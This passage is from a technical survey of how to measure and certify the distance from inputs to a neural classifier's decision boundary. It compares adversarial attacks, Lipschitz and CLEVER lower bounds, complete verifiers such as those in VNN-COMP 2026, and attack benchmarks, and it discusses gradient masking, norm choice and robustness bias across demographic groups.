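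Another approach is to design a network with more regular gradients rather than estimate the radius for an existing one. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues prove in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* that if a smooth score has a gradient of length 1 throughout an open set containing the boundary, then near the boundary its absolute value equals the distance to the boundary. The straight line along the gradient there leads to the nearest boundary point. An example is f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1, whose boundary is a sphere of radius 1.

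A smooth function whose gradient has length 1 across the whole space must be affine, so a useful network needs some points where the gradient doesn't exist. The design keeps the gradient at length 1 everywhere else. It uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of vectors, and replaces ReLU with functions such as the absolute value, which never reduce a gradient to zero. A final layer gives the difference between any two class scores a gradient of length 1 too.

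Because of the kinks, the score of such a network is in general only a lower bound on the distance. For example, min(x₁, x₂) has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. At (−1, −1) it equals −1, but its nearest zero is the origin, 1.41 away. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that this lower bound holds for any score that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The bound requires neither smoothness nor an estimated radius, and computing it takes one evaluation of the network.

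### Why iterated attacks need a separate bound

The theorem bounds t, the length of a single line segment in the direction of the gradient at the input. DeepFool changes direction after each step, and DDN and the penalty methods use gradients from many points, so the argument about the line and the slab doesn't apply to their paths. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack's measured distance is below ρd.

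For example, with the piecewise linear score from the DeepFool section, the boundary is at distance 1 from x = 1. Following the straight line gives this distance exactly, while DeepFool jumps to −1 and gives a distance of 2.

The two kinds of result can still be combined. Suppose that t = 0.12 for an input and that the radius for ρ = 1.461 is in fact 0.13. The boundary is then at least 0.082 away. If DDN finds a class-changing perturbation of length 0.10, the boundary distance lies between 0.082, which comes from t, and 0.10, which is the attack's improved upper limit. Dividing the attack's own result by ρ gives a weaker lower limit of 0.068, which is valid only because the attack's perturbation is no longer than the straight-line one.

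The convergence argument in the DeepFool section gives a separate bound for DeepFool with two classes. The first step has length s ≤ d(1 + k/2), where k = dM/m as before, and the whole path is no longer than s/(1 − h), where h = sM/(2m). At k = 0.135, DeepFool's perturbation before the final stretch is therefore at most 15% longer than the boundary distance, if the limits m and M hold in a ball around the input with that maximum length as its radius. The argument relies on DeepFool's Newton steps, so DDN and the penalty methods would need a different proof.

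## Checking measured distances against stronger attacks and proofs

An attack's measured distance is never less than the boundary distance, but for most trained networks no theorem limits how much larger it can be. Researchers therefore check measured distances by running other attacks, which may find shorter perturbations, and by computing lower bounds, which are radii within which no perturbation changes the class.

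### What an attack result proves

Suppose three attacks run on the same input. The first returns a class-changing perturbation of length 0.4, the second returns one of length 0.3, and the third finds nothing. The boundary distance is then at most 0.3, because adding the second perturbation to the input changes the class. The other two results don't lower this bound. The boundary could still be 0.01 away, in a direction that all three attacks missed.

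Keeping the smallest distance found for each input can only improve the estimate, however weak some of the attacks are. Inputs on which every attack fails need more care. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the attacks used by Siedel and colleagues found no adversarial example for 4% of 500 images. The researchers assigned these images the largest distance measured on any other image, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance.

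Even a successful attack can be doubtful when its result lies very close to the boundary, because two programs may add the same numbers in a different order, get slightly different scores and disagree about the class. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an annual contest for verifiers deals with this. The organisers run every submitted counterexample through one fixed program. If the resulting scores miss the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overrule another tool's proof. Minimum-norm attacks aim for points this close to the boundary, which is a good reason to make them step slightly across it.

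### Why attacks miss short perturbations

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are too small or uninformative to guide an attack even though adversarial examples exist. The flat region of the two-unit network from earlier sections is a simple case. The loss function can also cause masking, even when the logits have useful gradients. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the logit margin multiplied by minus the softmax value of the wrong class. At a margin of 110, that value is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, so the computed gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction.

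Multiplying all the logits by 10 can therefore make a network with a harmless margin of 11 look strongly defended without moving the boundary. Weak attacks have made many defences look better than they were. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences that a single machine-learning conference had accepted.

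A badly chosen target class has a similar effect. If the nearest input of class B is 0.5 away and the nearest input of class C is 2 away, an attack that only accepts class C cannot return less than 2. The classifier's scores don't reliably show which class is nearest. Trying every target avoids this problem and is practical with ten classes, but on ImageNet it takes 999 runs per image. Scionis and colleagues target the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and accept any change of class along the way. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves 990 untargeted on ImageNet.

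### Lower bounds from Lipschitz constants

A lower bound requires a limit on how fast the scores can change. Let g = f_c − f_k be the score difference between the predicted class and a rival. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of g if

|g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖ for all inputs x and z.

If z is a point where the two classes tie, g(z) = 0, and the inequality becomes ‖z − x‖ ≥ g(x)/L. The tie is therefore at least g(x)/L away. With several rivals, each with its own constant, the boundary distance satisfies

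ρ(x) ≥ min over k ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / L_k.

The smallest valid L is the largest dual norm that the gradient of g reaches anywhere. For an affine classifier this is the dual norm of the weights, and the bound equals the exact distance. In the two-unit network, with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), the gradient's ℓ2 length is 0, 1 or √2, so L = √2:

| Input | Logit margin | Lipschitz bound | Boundary distance |
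|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| (0.2, −0.05) | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| (1.5, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The bound is valid even at the last input, where the gradient is zero and a gradient attack cannot start.

L is hard to find for a deep network. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so L is at most the product of the largest factors by which the weight matrices can stretch a vector. This product is often much larger than L, because no single direction gets the maximum stretch in every layer. If each of ten layers stretches by half its maximum, the product is 1,024 times too large, which makes the lower bound 1,024 times too small.

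A local Lipschitz constant can give a larger lower bound on the distance to the boundary than a global one. If L holds within a radius R of the input x, the boundary is at least min(R, g(x)/L) away. A proof that L holds must still cover every point in that ball.

### CLEVER and the effect of gradient masking

CLEVER estimates the local constant by sampling instead of proving it. It draws batches of random points from a ball around the input and records the largest gradient norm of g in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima and uses that upper limit as its estimate of L.

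The sampled gradients can never exceed the true maximum. The fitted distribution extrapolates beyond them, but only from the gradients that were sampled. If the resulting estimate of L is too small, the "lower bound" will be too large.

A CIFAR-10 input could have a margin of 1 that falls, in one direction, by 0.1 per unit of ℓ2 distance up to a distance of 0.5 and by 1,000 per unit after that. The boundary would then be about 0.50 away. CLEVER samples points from a ball of radius 1 around the input. In 3,072 dimensions, a random point in that ball is typically displaced by only 0.018 along any given direction, and it would have to be displaced about 28 times as far to reach the steep part. If the margin depends only on this direction, every sampled gradient has length 0.1, and CLEVER estimates the distance as min(1, 1/0.1) = 1, twice the true distance. Siedel and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis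 in which Goodfellow attributes such errors to gradient masking.

Siedel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the distance with CLEVER and used attacks to find an upper bound. They repeated very small PGD steps until the class changed, ran a second attack suited to the norm (HopSkipJumpAttack for ℓ∞, Carlini–Wagner for ℓ2 and ElasticNet for ℓ1), and kept the shorter perturbation. They tested 500 CIFAR-10 images on three networks of similar design. One had ordinary training, one was also trained on randomly altered images, and one had adversarial training.

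| Training | Norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | CLEVER scores above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Random alterations | ℓ2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarial | ℓ2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Random alterations | ℓ∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |

A CLEVER score above the attack distance is certainly wrong, so the last column gives a minimum failure rate.

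The network trained on random alterations did worst. The group suggests that this training may have made the network smooth at random points, which CLEVER samples, without making it smooth in the worst directions. For ℓ1 on the ordinary network, the error was in the opposite direction, and the mean score was about 20 times smaller than the mean attack distance.

Raising the number of samples per estimate from 25 to 512,000 cut the share of wrong ℓ2 scores on the ordinary network from 37% to 15%, but increased the running time for the 500 images from 15 minutes to over 18 hours. Siedel and colleagues conclude that a reliable lower bound needs a verification method with guarantees.

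### Complete verification

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it returns either a proof or a counterexample for every radius tested. An incomplete verifier may return neither. With a complete verifier, the binary search can find the critical ε to any desired precision.

For a ReLU network, the verifier could in principle check each pattern of active and inactive units separately, because the scores are affine once the pattern is fixed. With 72 hidden units there are up to 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, patterns. Most current tools use branch and bound to avoid checking them all. They start with a quickly computed lower bound on the logit margin over the whole ball. If this bound is positive, the ball is safe. If not, they pick a unit and compute a new bound for each of its two cases, active and inactive.

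For example, let the margin be g = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) for a single input value x between −1 and 1. Bounding each unit on its own gives a maximum of 1 for both, so g ≥ −0.5, which doesn't prove that the margin is positive. But one unit always outputs zero: the second when x ≥ 0, and the first when x ≤ 0. Splitting the range once, at x = 0, therefore gives g ≥ 0.5 on both sides, which proves that the margin is positive.

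In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially. Carlini and colleagues, citing earlier work by Katz, note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition illustrates why by turning logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. This problem, called 3-SAT, is itself NP-complete.

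Here 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", a unit that computes max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. Subtracting all these outputs from 1 gives a score that reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Two more units per variable can rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that could quickly decide, for every such network, whether any input reaches a score of 1 could also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

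NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues put the limit at a few hundred units. The 2026 competition included much larger networks, such as small vision transformers and an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, though the tools may not have solved every query.

The clearest measure of how much verifiers can now prove comes from six convolutional networks that Kaulen contributed, trained with methods meant to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that went on to win the competition, had 1,000 seconds per query and left 2,994 of 60,000 queries (5%) unanswered. On the hardest network, it left 14.3% unanswered. That network classified 85.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the verifier certified 60.3% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. For a network of the same design trained for 8/255, the figures were 57.7%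 and 34.6%.

Each of these queries tests one radius, so narrowing an interval of 0.03 to less than 0.001 takes five queries. Queries at radii closest to the boundary distance tend to be the slowest because they leave the verifier little slack. Computing exact distances is therefore still impractical for large, ordinarily trained image classifiers.

Verifiers also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample. The winner made one such error in more than 3,000 solved tasks, and an early prototype made 955. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

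### Attacks compared with exact distances

Small networks allow a direct test of how far attacks overshoot the shortest adversarial perturbation. Carlini and colleagues trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units, plus an adversarially trained copy. For each of ten images, they targeted the nine other classes, giving 90 searches per network and norm. Each search began with the perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. The verifier Reluplex then narrowed the range for the length of the shortest targeted perturbation to less than 0.001.

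| Network and norm | Searches completed | Mean Carlini–Wagner distance | Mean shortest distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Only six searches finished for ℓ1 on the ordinary network, which is too few to interpret. The averages are encouraging, but they cover only the searches that Reluplex could complete, and the attack may have done worse on the others. In many cases the shortest perturbation was 30% or 40% shorter than the one the attack found.

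The cause was local minima. At the original image, the gradient often pointed away from the shortest perturbation. Gradient descent found that perturbation if the group first took a small step in the right direction. Random first steps helped little, so restarts of this kind are of little use to an attacker who doesn't already know the right direction.

If the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it also often did badly for others. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the shortest ℓ∞ perturbations were 21% to 47% shorter than those the attack found, so trying every target class would not have corrected the error.

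The comparison between the two networks was more reliable than the individual distances. Across the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean shortest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's distances gave nearly the same factor, 4.3. But in seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the shortest distance, by an average of 12.8%.

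*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits Tjeng and colleagues (2017) with a more efficient search for the exact distance. Their mixed-integer program gives each uncertain ReLU unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The α,β-CROWN team still uses a similar formulation for smaller networks.

For larger networks, an attack can apply the exact method to one region at a time. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) solves a convex problem to find the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that ends in a given affine region. Solving it for every region would give the boundary distance, but there are far too many regions. The attack starts from images of other classes, moves each to the boundary by binary search, and then checks up to 500 regions near the best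 point found so far.

The results exposed a large error on one well-known MNIST network, which Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. The table gives its robust accuracy on 500 images under ℓ2 attacks:

| ℓ2 budget | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | PGD with 10,000 restarts | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8% | 88.8% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.2% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
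| 2.0 | 91.8% | 64.4% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 90.4% | 53.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |

Under the Carlini–Wagner attack with a budget of 2.0, the network appeared far more robust in ℓ2 than an ordinarily trained one, at 64.4% against 0.6%. Under the linear-region attack, the figures were 3.2% and 0.2%. Nearly all the apparent ℓ2 robustness had come from the attacks' failure to find adversarial examples within the budget. Gradient masking is a likely explanation, because the linear-region attack does not follow the gradient of a loss away from the input.

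The established attacks did better on three CIFAR-10 networks. Carlini–Wagner's estimate of robust accuracy was at most 1.8 percentage points above the lowest found, and the linear-region attack's was at most 1.4 above. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on the network, and good results on one network are weak evidence for another. The linear-region attack is also slow, taking 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55 hours for Carlini–Wagner and less than a minute for DeepFool.

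### The best result from a pool of attacks

When exact distances are infeasible to compute, researchers compare attacks with each other. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, a benchmark that ran 102 attack implementations on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Every attack had the same query limit, with each forward or backward pass through the network counting as one query. The benchmark records the best perturbation found during a run, even if the attack itself would return the last one.

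For each input, AttackBench then takes the shortest perturbation that any of the attacks found. The robustness curve of these shortest distances is the attack frontier. An attack's score, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index, depends on how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

AOI = (R − A) / (R − A\*).

A is the area under the attack's curve and A\* is the area under the frontier, both measured up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. R is the area if accuracy stayed at its ordinary value up to that budget. An attack that matches the frontier scores 1, or 100%.

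The earlier test set has five inputs, one misclassified and the others at distances 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The ordinary accuracy is 80% and the frontier reaches zero at 2, so R = 1.6 and A\* = 1. An attack that overestimates every distance by 20% has A = 1.12, because the area is measured only up to distance 2, and it scores 80%. An attack that overestimates them by 1% scores 99%.

Different implementations of the same attack can score very differently. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Siedel and colleagues found that the lower-scoring library's versions of PGD continued to the full budget after the class had changed, which makes them useless for measuring distance.

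Scionis and colleagues build on AttackBench by combining attacks. They used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model and norm. They tested ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, the number of changed values. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, all with targeted versions and most with random restarts. A single run could use up to 1,000 queries.

Running the whole pool on every new model would be wasteful, so the group chose smaller ensembles. They began with no attacks, then repeatedly added an attack or gave more queries to one already chosen, whichever added the most AOI per extra query. They saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They used 17 of the models to choose the ensembles and held out the other 13 for testing.

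For comparison they used AutoAttack, which only gives robust accuracy at one budget at a time. They ran it at ten budgets per model and drew straight lines between the results, which adds some error to its curve. The table counts the held-out models, out of 13, on which the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack:

| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Standard budget: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries |
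|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 / 12 / 13 | 2 / 7 / 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 / 12 / 12 | 13 / 13 / 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 5 / 5 |

The ensembles did less well in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at the single standard budget, where AutoAttack needs no interpolation. The differences in ℓ∞ were small, averaging 0.2 percentage points in AutoAttack's favour at 12,000 queries. In ℓ2, robust accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower under the ensembles than under AutoAttack. On one ImageNet model at an ℓ2 budget of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble.

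AutoAttack usually needed fewer queries, averaging between 192 and 7,006 per image on the held-out models. But each run of the ensembles gives a distance for every image, and therefore the whole curve.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Risse and colleagues found that robustness curves can cross, so a ranking may depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

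One crossing is between a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and another trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the ℓ∞-trained model has higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack (71.1% versus 58.9%), but the other model is more robust at larger budgets.

The group proposes the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance measured for any of the models and plot a curve of these distances. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the curve of largest distances. The area under a complete robustness curve equals the mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero, so the index ranks models by mean measured distance.

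Of the two crossing models, the one trained against all three norms scores 60.4 and the ℓ∞-trained one scores 59.5, the reverse of their order at the standard budget. The scores are close even though one model resists small perturbations better and the other resists large ones better.

The choice of norm matters even more. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first for ℓ∞ ranks 13th of 20 for ℓ0, 14th for ℓ1 and 16th for ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 perturbations is in the top three for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 16th for ℓ∞.

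### Why agreement between attacks is not proof

On the held-out models, the largest ensembles had mean AOI scores of 98.9% in ℓ1 and 99.6% in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. These scores measure how close the ensembles come to the best results in the pool. If every attack in the pool overestimates a distance by a factor of two, the frontier does too, and an attack that matches it still scores 100%. A stronger attack would lower the frontier and the existing attacks' scores.

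Even a large pool of attacks can miss adversarial examples within a given distance. Before the linear-region attack existed, a group that included Rauber ran 11 attacks of various kinds on the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues and kept the best result for each image. The robust accuracy was still 35% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Croce and colleagues report that the linear-region attack alone reduced it to 25.8%.

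A pool is most convincing when its attacks fail independently. If ten attacks each miss the shortest perturbation on 10% of inputs, and their failures are unrelated, all ten will miss it on one input in ten billion. If they all fail on the same inputs, the pool will miss it on 10%, like a single attack. Carlini and colleagues found correlated errors across target classes, which suggests that real attacks are closer to the second case, at least when they all start at the input and follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks in their pool, and they acknowledge that this makes their results unreliable for models with masked gradients. Adding attacks that use only labels, or that start from another class, would make the pool more varied.

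The verification competition includes SoundnessBench, a set of networks with deliberately planted counterexamples that PGD and similar attacks have difficulty finding. A researcher who ran only such attacks could conclude that the inputs were safe, even though the networks were built to change class within the radius.

The same limit applies to comparisons between models. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model early if its curve at 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve at 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new model's curve. The rule correctly predicts the outcome of the full test with the same ensemble. It doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper limit and a stronger attack might lower it. Proving that one model has a larger boundary distance than another at an input requires a certified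 lower bound for the first model that exceeds the measured distance for the second.

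## What the distance says about robustness and what it leaves out

Even an exact distance to the boundary gives only the length of the shortest change to an input that alters its predicted class. It does not show how many other changes of similar length would also alter the class, or whether any of these changes is likely to occur.

### Reasons to use the distance

Bosman and colleagues argue that the distance avoids two weaknesses of robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Someone has to choose the budget, often without knowing how large a perturbation to expect. Robust accuracy also doesn't show how much perturbation an individual input tolerates, so it can hide differences between networks with the same score.

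Distance to the boundary can vary widely between inputs. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* describes two images whose nearest known boundary points, for the same classifier of ships and planes, are 0.178 and 2.14 away in ℓ2. If 2.14 is the true distance for the second image, an attack with a budget of 0.5 must fail on it, but that failure doesn't show that the boundary is more than four times as far away as the budget.

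The distance also guarantees that no shorter perturbation in the chosen norm will change the model's prediction, whether the perturbation comes from an attacker, a faulty sensor or file compression.

For two classes and the ℓ2 norm, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that distances largely determine the error rate under attack. Let E₀ be the amount by which a classifier's ordinary error rate exceeds the lowest possible one, and let Eᵣ be the amount by which its error rate under perturbations of length up to r exceeds that same minimum. Let Bᵣ be the probability that a perturbation of length up to r can change the predicted class, which is essentially the share of inputs within r of the boundary. Then

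½(E₀ + Bᵣ) ≤ Eᵣ ≤ E₀ + Bᵣ.

If E₀ is 2 percentage points and 10% of inputs lie within r of the boundary, attacks raise the error rate to between 6 and 12 points above the minimum.

### Distance and the volume of errors

Suppose the boundary is flat, at ℓ2 distance d from the input, and every point beyond it is misclassified. Independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every input value also has standard deviation σ along the direction to the nearest boundary point. The noise changes the class when it moves the input more than d in that direction, which has probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 16% at d = σ, 2.3% at d = 2σ and 0.13% at d = 3σ.

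Now suppose the errors fill only a thin spike that begins at the same nearest boundary point. The noise pushes the input into the spike only if it moves the input by more than d in the right direction and by less than 0.1σ in each of, say, ten other directions. Each of these ten extra conditions has a probability of about 8%, so together they reduce the error rate by a factor of about 10¹¹.

At the other extreme, the classifier might assign the original class only to the ball of radius d around the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise typically has length √3072 × σ, or about 55σ, so it almost always moves the image outside a ball of radius 2σ.

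| Region of errors, with the nearest one at d = 2σ | Share of noisy CIFAR-10 images with a new class |
|---|---|
| Thin spike | 0.00000000002% |
| Half-space | 2.3% |
| Everything outside a ball of radius d | almost 100% |

The boundary distance is the same in all three cases, so they are equally easy to attack for someone who can compute the shortest perturbation. But they would be very different for a user worried about a noisy camera. Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their work, since inputs at the same distance can have unsafe neighbourhoods of different sizes.

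Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that deep networks withstand random noise fairly well even though adversarial examples are close. They conclude that the boundary is near in a few directions and far away in most. This is also true of a flat boundary, so it doesn't imply that the boundary has spikes. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, so a flat boundary is typically at least 55 times as far away in that direction. Distinguishing a spike from a flat boundary requires comparing the actual error rate under noise with Φ(−d/σ), the error rate for a flat boundary at distance d under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

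The formula can also estimate the distance from the share of noisy copies that change class. If 1% change class at σ = 0.1, a flat boundary would be 0.23 away. If the nearest part of the boundary is a spike, the same calculation could greatly overestimate the distance.

A measure based on noise suits a different purpose. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) uses "persistence", the largest noise level up to which at least a chosen share of noisy copies keeps the original class. With a share of 70%, persistence is 1.9d for a half-space and about d/56 for the ball in the table. It is infinite for the spike, because no noise level puts 30% of the copies inside.

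### Norms, units and rotations

A distance in one norm can give a poor idea of robustness in another. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, tested two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives their accuracy under PGD:

| Attack and budget | Network trained against ℓ2 | Network trained against ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 87% |
| ℓ1, 0.5 | 91% | 87% |
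| ℓ2, 0.5 | 75% | 66% |
| ℓ∞, 0.025 | 54% | 68% |

The ℓ2-trained network is better under the ℓ2 attack and worse under the ℓ∞ attack. Garaev and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ attacks are more dangerous in general, but the budgets are not comparable. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.025 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.39, almost three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ1 budget of 0.5 is far tighter, because the perturbation can reach an ℓ2 length of 0.5 only if the whole change falls on one value.

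Changing the units of a measurement can also change which inputs are closest to the boundary. Suppose a classifier predicts class A when two measurements, x₁ and x₂, are both positive. The input (1, 3) is at distance 1 from the boundary, and (3, 2) is at distance 2. If we record x₁ in millimetres instead of centimetres, the inputs become (10, 3) and (30, 2), at distances 3 and 2, so the first input is now farther from the boundary. Pixels avoid this problem because they share a natural scale, unlike features such as a patient's age and blood pressure. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* recommends leaving the choice of distance to practitioners who understand the data.

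Some harmless changes are also very large in every common norm. If an image shows a white vertical bar, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, on a black background, shifting the bar sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 white. This change has an ℓ2 length of 6.3 and an ℓ∞ length of 1. Rotating the bar by 6° about its centre moves its ends by about a pixel, with similar effects there. The ℓ2 distances that attacks measure on MNIST are mostly much shorter than 6.3, so they don't guarantee that the class stays the same after such a shift. An ℓ∞ distance doesn't guarantee this either, because it is at most 0.5 for any image that the classifier puts in a different class from uniform grey. Robustness to shifts and rotations needs its own measure, such as the smallest angle of rotation that changes the class.

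### How distances vary between inputs

Bosman and colleagues measured the boundary distance, called the critical ε in verification research, for up to 100 training images and 100 test images on each of 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks. For 11 of the networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. Such a distribution has a long tail of very robust inputs.

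If the pattern holds, two numbers describe the whole robustness curve. For example, if the natural logarithms of the distances have a standard deviation of 0.7, then 84% of distances exceed half the median and 16% exceed twice the median. The group suggests that this could reduce the number of inputs that need verification. However, a test on about 100 images can easily miss a moderate departure from the pattern, especially in the tails, where the most fragile inputs are. Most of the adversarially trained networks in the same study did not follow a log-normal distribution.

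The distances on training and test images did not differ significantly, so these networks were not noticeably more robust on images they had learned from.

An image's distance to the boundary depends on both the image and the network. Bosman and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the distances of the same images on different networks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, and ranged from 0.13 to 0.82 for individual pairs of networks. The images that are fragile on one network are therefore only a rough guide to which are fragile on another. The networks' robustness curves also cross. At a budget of 0.012, the network with the highest median distance on training images was robust on 93% of images, compared with 100% for another network, but at 0.04 the figures were 66% and 49%.

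### Differences between groups

An average distance can also hide differences between groups of people. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "robustness bias" for cases where one group's inputs lie significantly closer to the boundary, or farther from it, than the rest. Even a perfectly accurate classifier can have this bias. In the paper's illustration, a boundary separates two classes without error, but perturbations up to a fixed size are enough to attack 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other. Another error-free boundary leaves 30% of each subgroup exposed.

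They measured the bias by comparing the areas under the groups' robustness curves, which amounts to comparing mean distances. For logistic regression, whose boundaries are flat, they computed the distances exactly. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner each matched the exact calculation on which side was more robust for 125 of 151 groups. This is fewer than expected, because DeepFool should be almost exact when the boundaries are flat.

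The group then used both attacks on five common image networks. The attacks agreed in 708 of 755 cases. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race, all five networks were less robust for people labelled Black. A separate estimate based on random noise gave the same result. It also showed lower robustness for ages 40 to 60, and higher robustness for ages 0 to 15 and for people labelled Asian. For other age groups, the direction varied between networks. Nanda and colleagues infer that both the data and the trained model contribute. They stress that predicting age from a face is a flawed task, which they use only as an example.

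Much of the bias appeared early. In the DeepFool measurements, 637 of the 755 differences already had their final direction after one pass through the training data. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. A network trained from scratch on UTKFace had almost no bias after one pass, when its predictions were still close to guesses.

These comparisons assume that an attack overestimates the distance by similar amounts for every group. DeepFool's error varies widely between networks, so it may also vary between groups. Agreement with another gradient-based attack doesn't rule this out.

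### When the logit margin gives the right order

Measuring distances takes many gradient computations per input, while the logit margin takes one evaluation of the network. The two are related by

distance = logit margin / average slope,

where the average slope is how much the margin falls per unit of distance along the shortest path to the boundary. If the slope were the same for every input, the margins would rank the inputs perfectly. But an input with a margin of 3 and a slope of 20 is 0.15 from the boundary, closer than one with a margin of 2 and a slope of 10, which is 0.2 away.

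A Lipschitz constant limits the margin's slope, but the slope can still vary between inputs, so ranking inputs by margin may not rank them by distance to the boundary. If a perturbation of length ε has changed the class, though, the boundary is within ε of the altered input, so that input's margin is at most ε times the constant. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) relies on this relationship to detect attacked inputs by their unusually small margins.

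Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a margin can be arbitrarily large at an input where the scores also change arbitrarily steeply nearby. We therefore can't infer from a large margin alone that the boundary is far away. Nor can we infer from steepness alone that it is close, because if a margin of 10 ripples by only 0.001 with a slope of 1,000, the boundary may still be far away.

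Their training method estimates steepness by flipping, shifting or partly erasing an image and dividing the change in the logits by the change in the pixels. It then generates adversarial examples for only the 20% to 30% of images with the highest ratios. In their experiments, robust accuracy was similar to or better than with other methods. But flips and shifts move an image far in pixel space, so the ratio measures the average change over a long path rather than the slope near the input.

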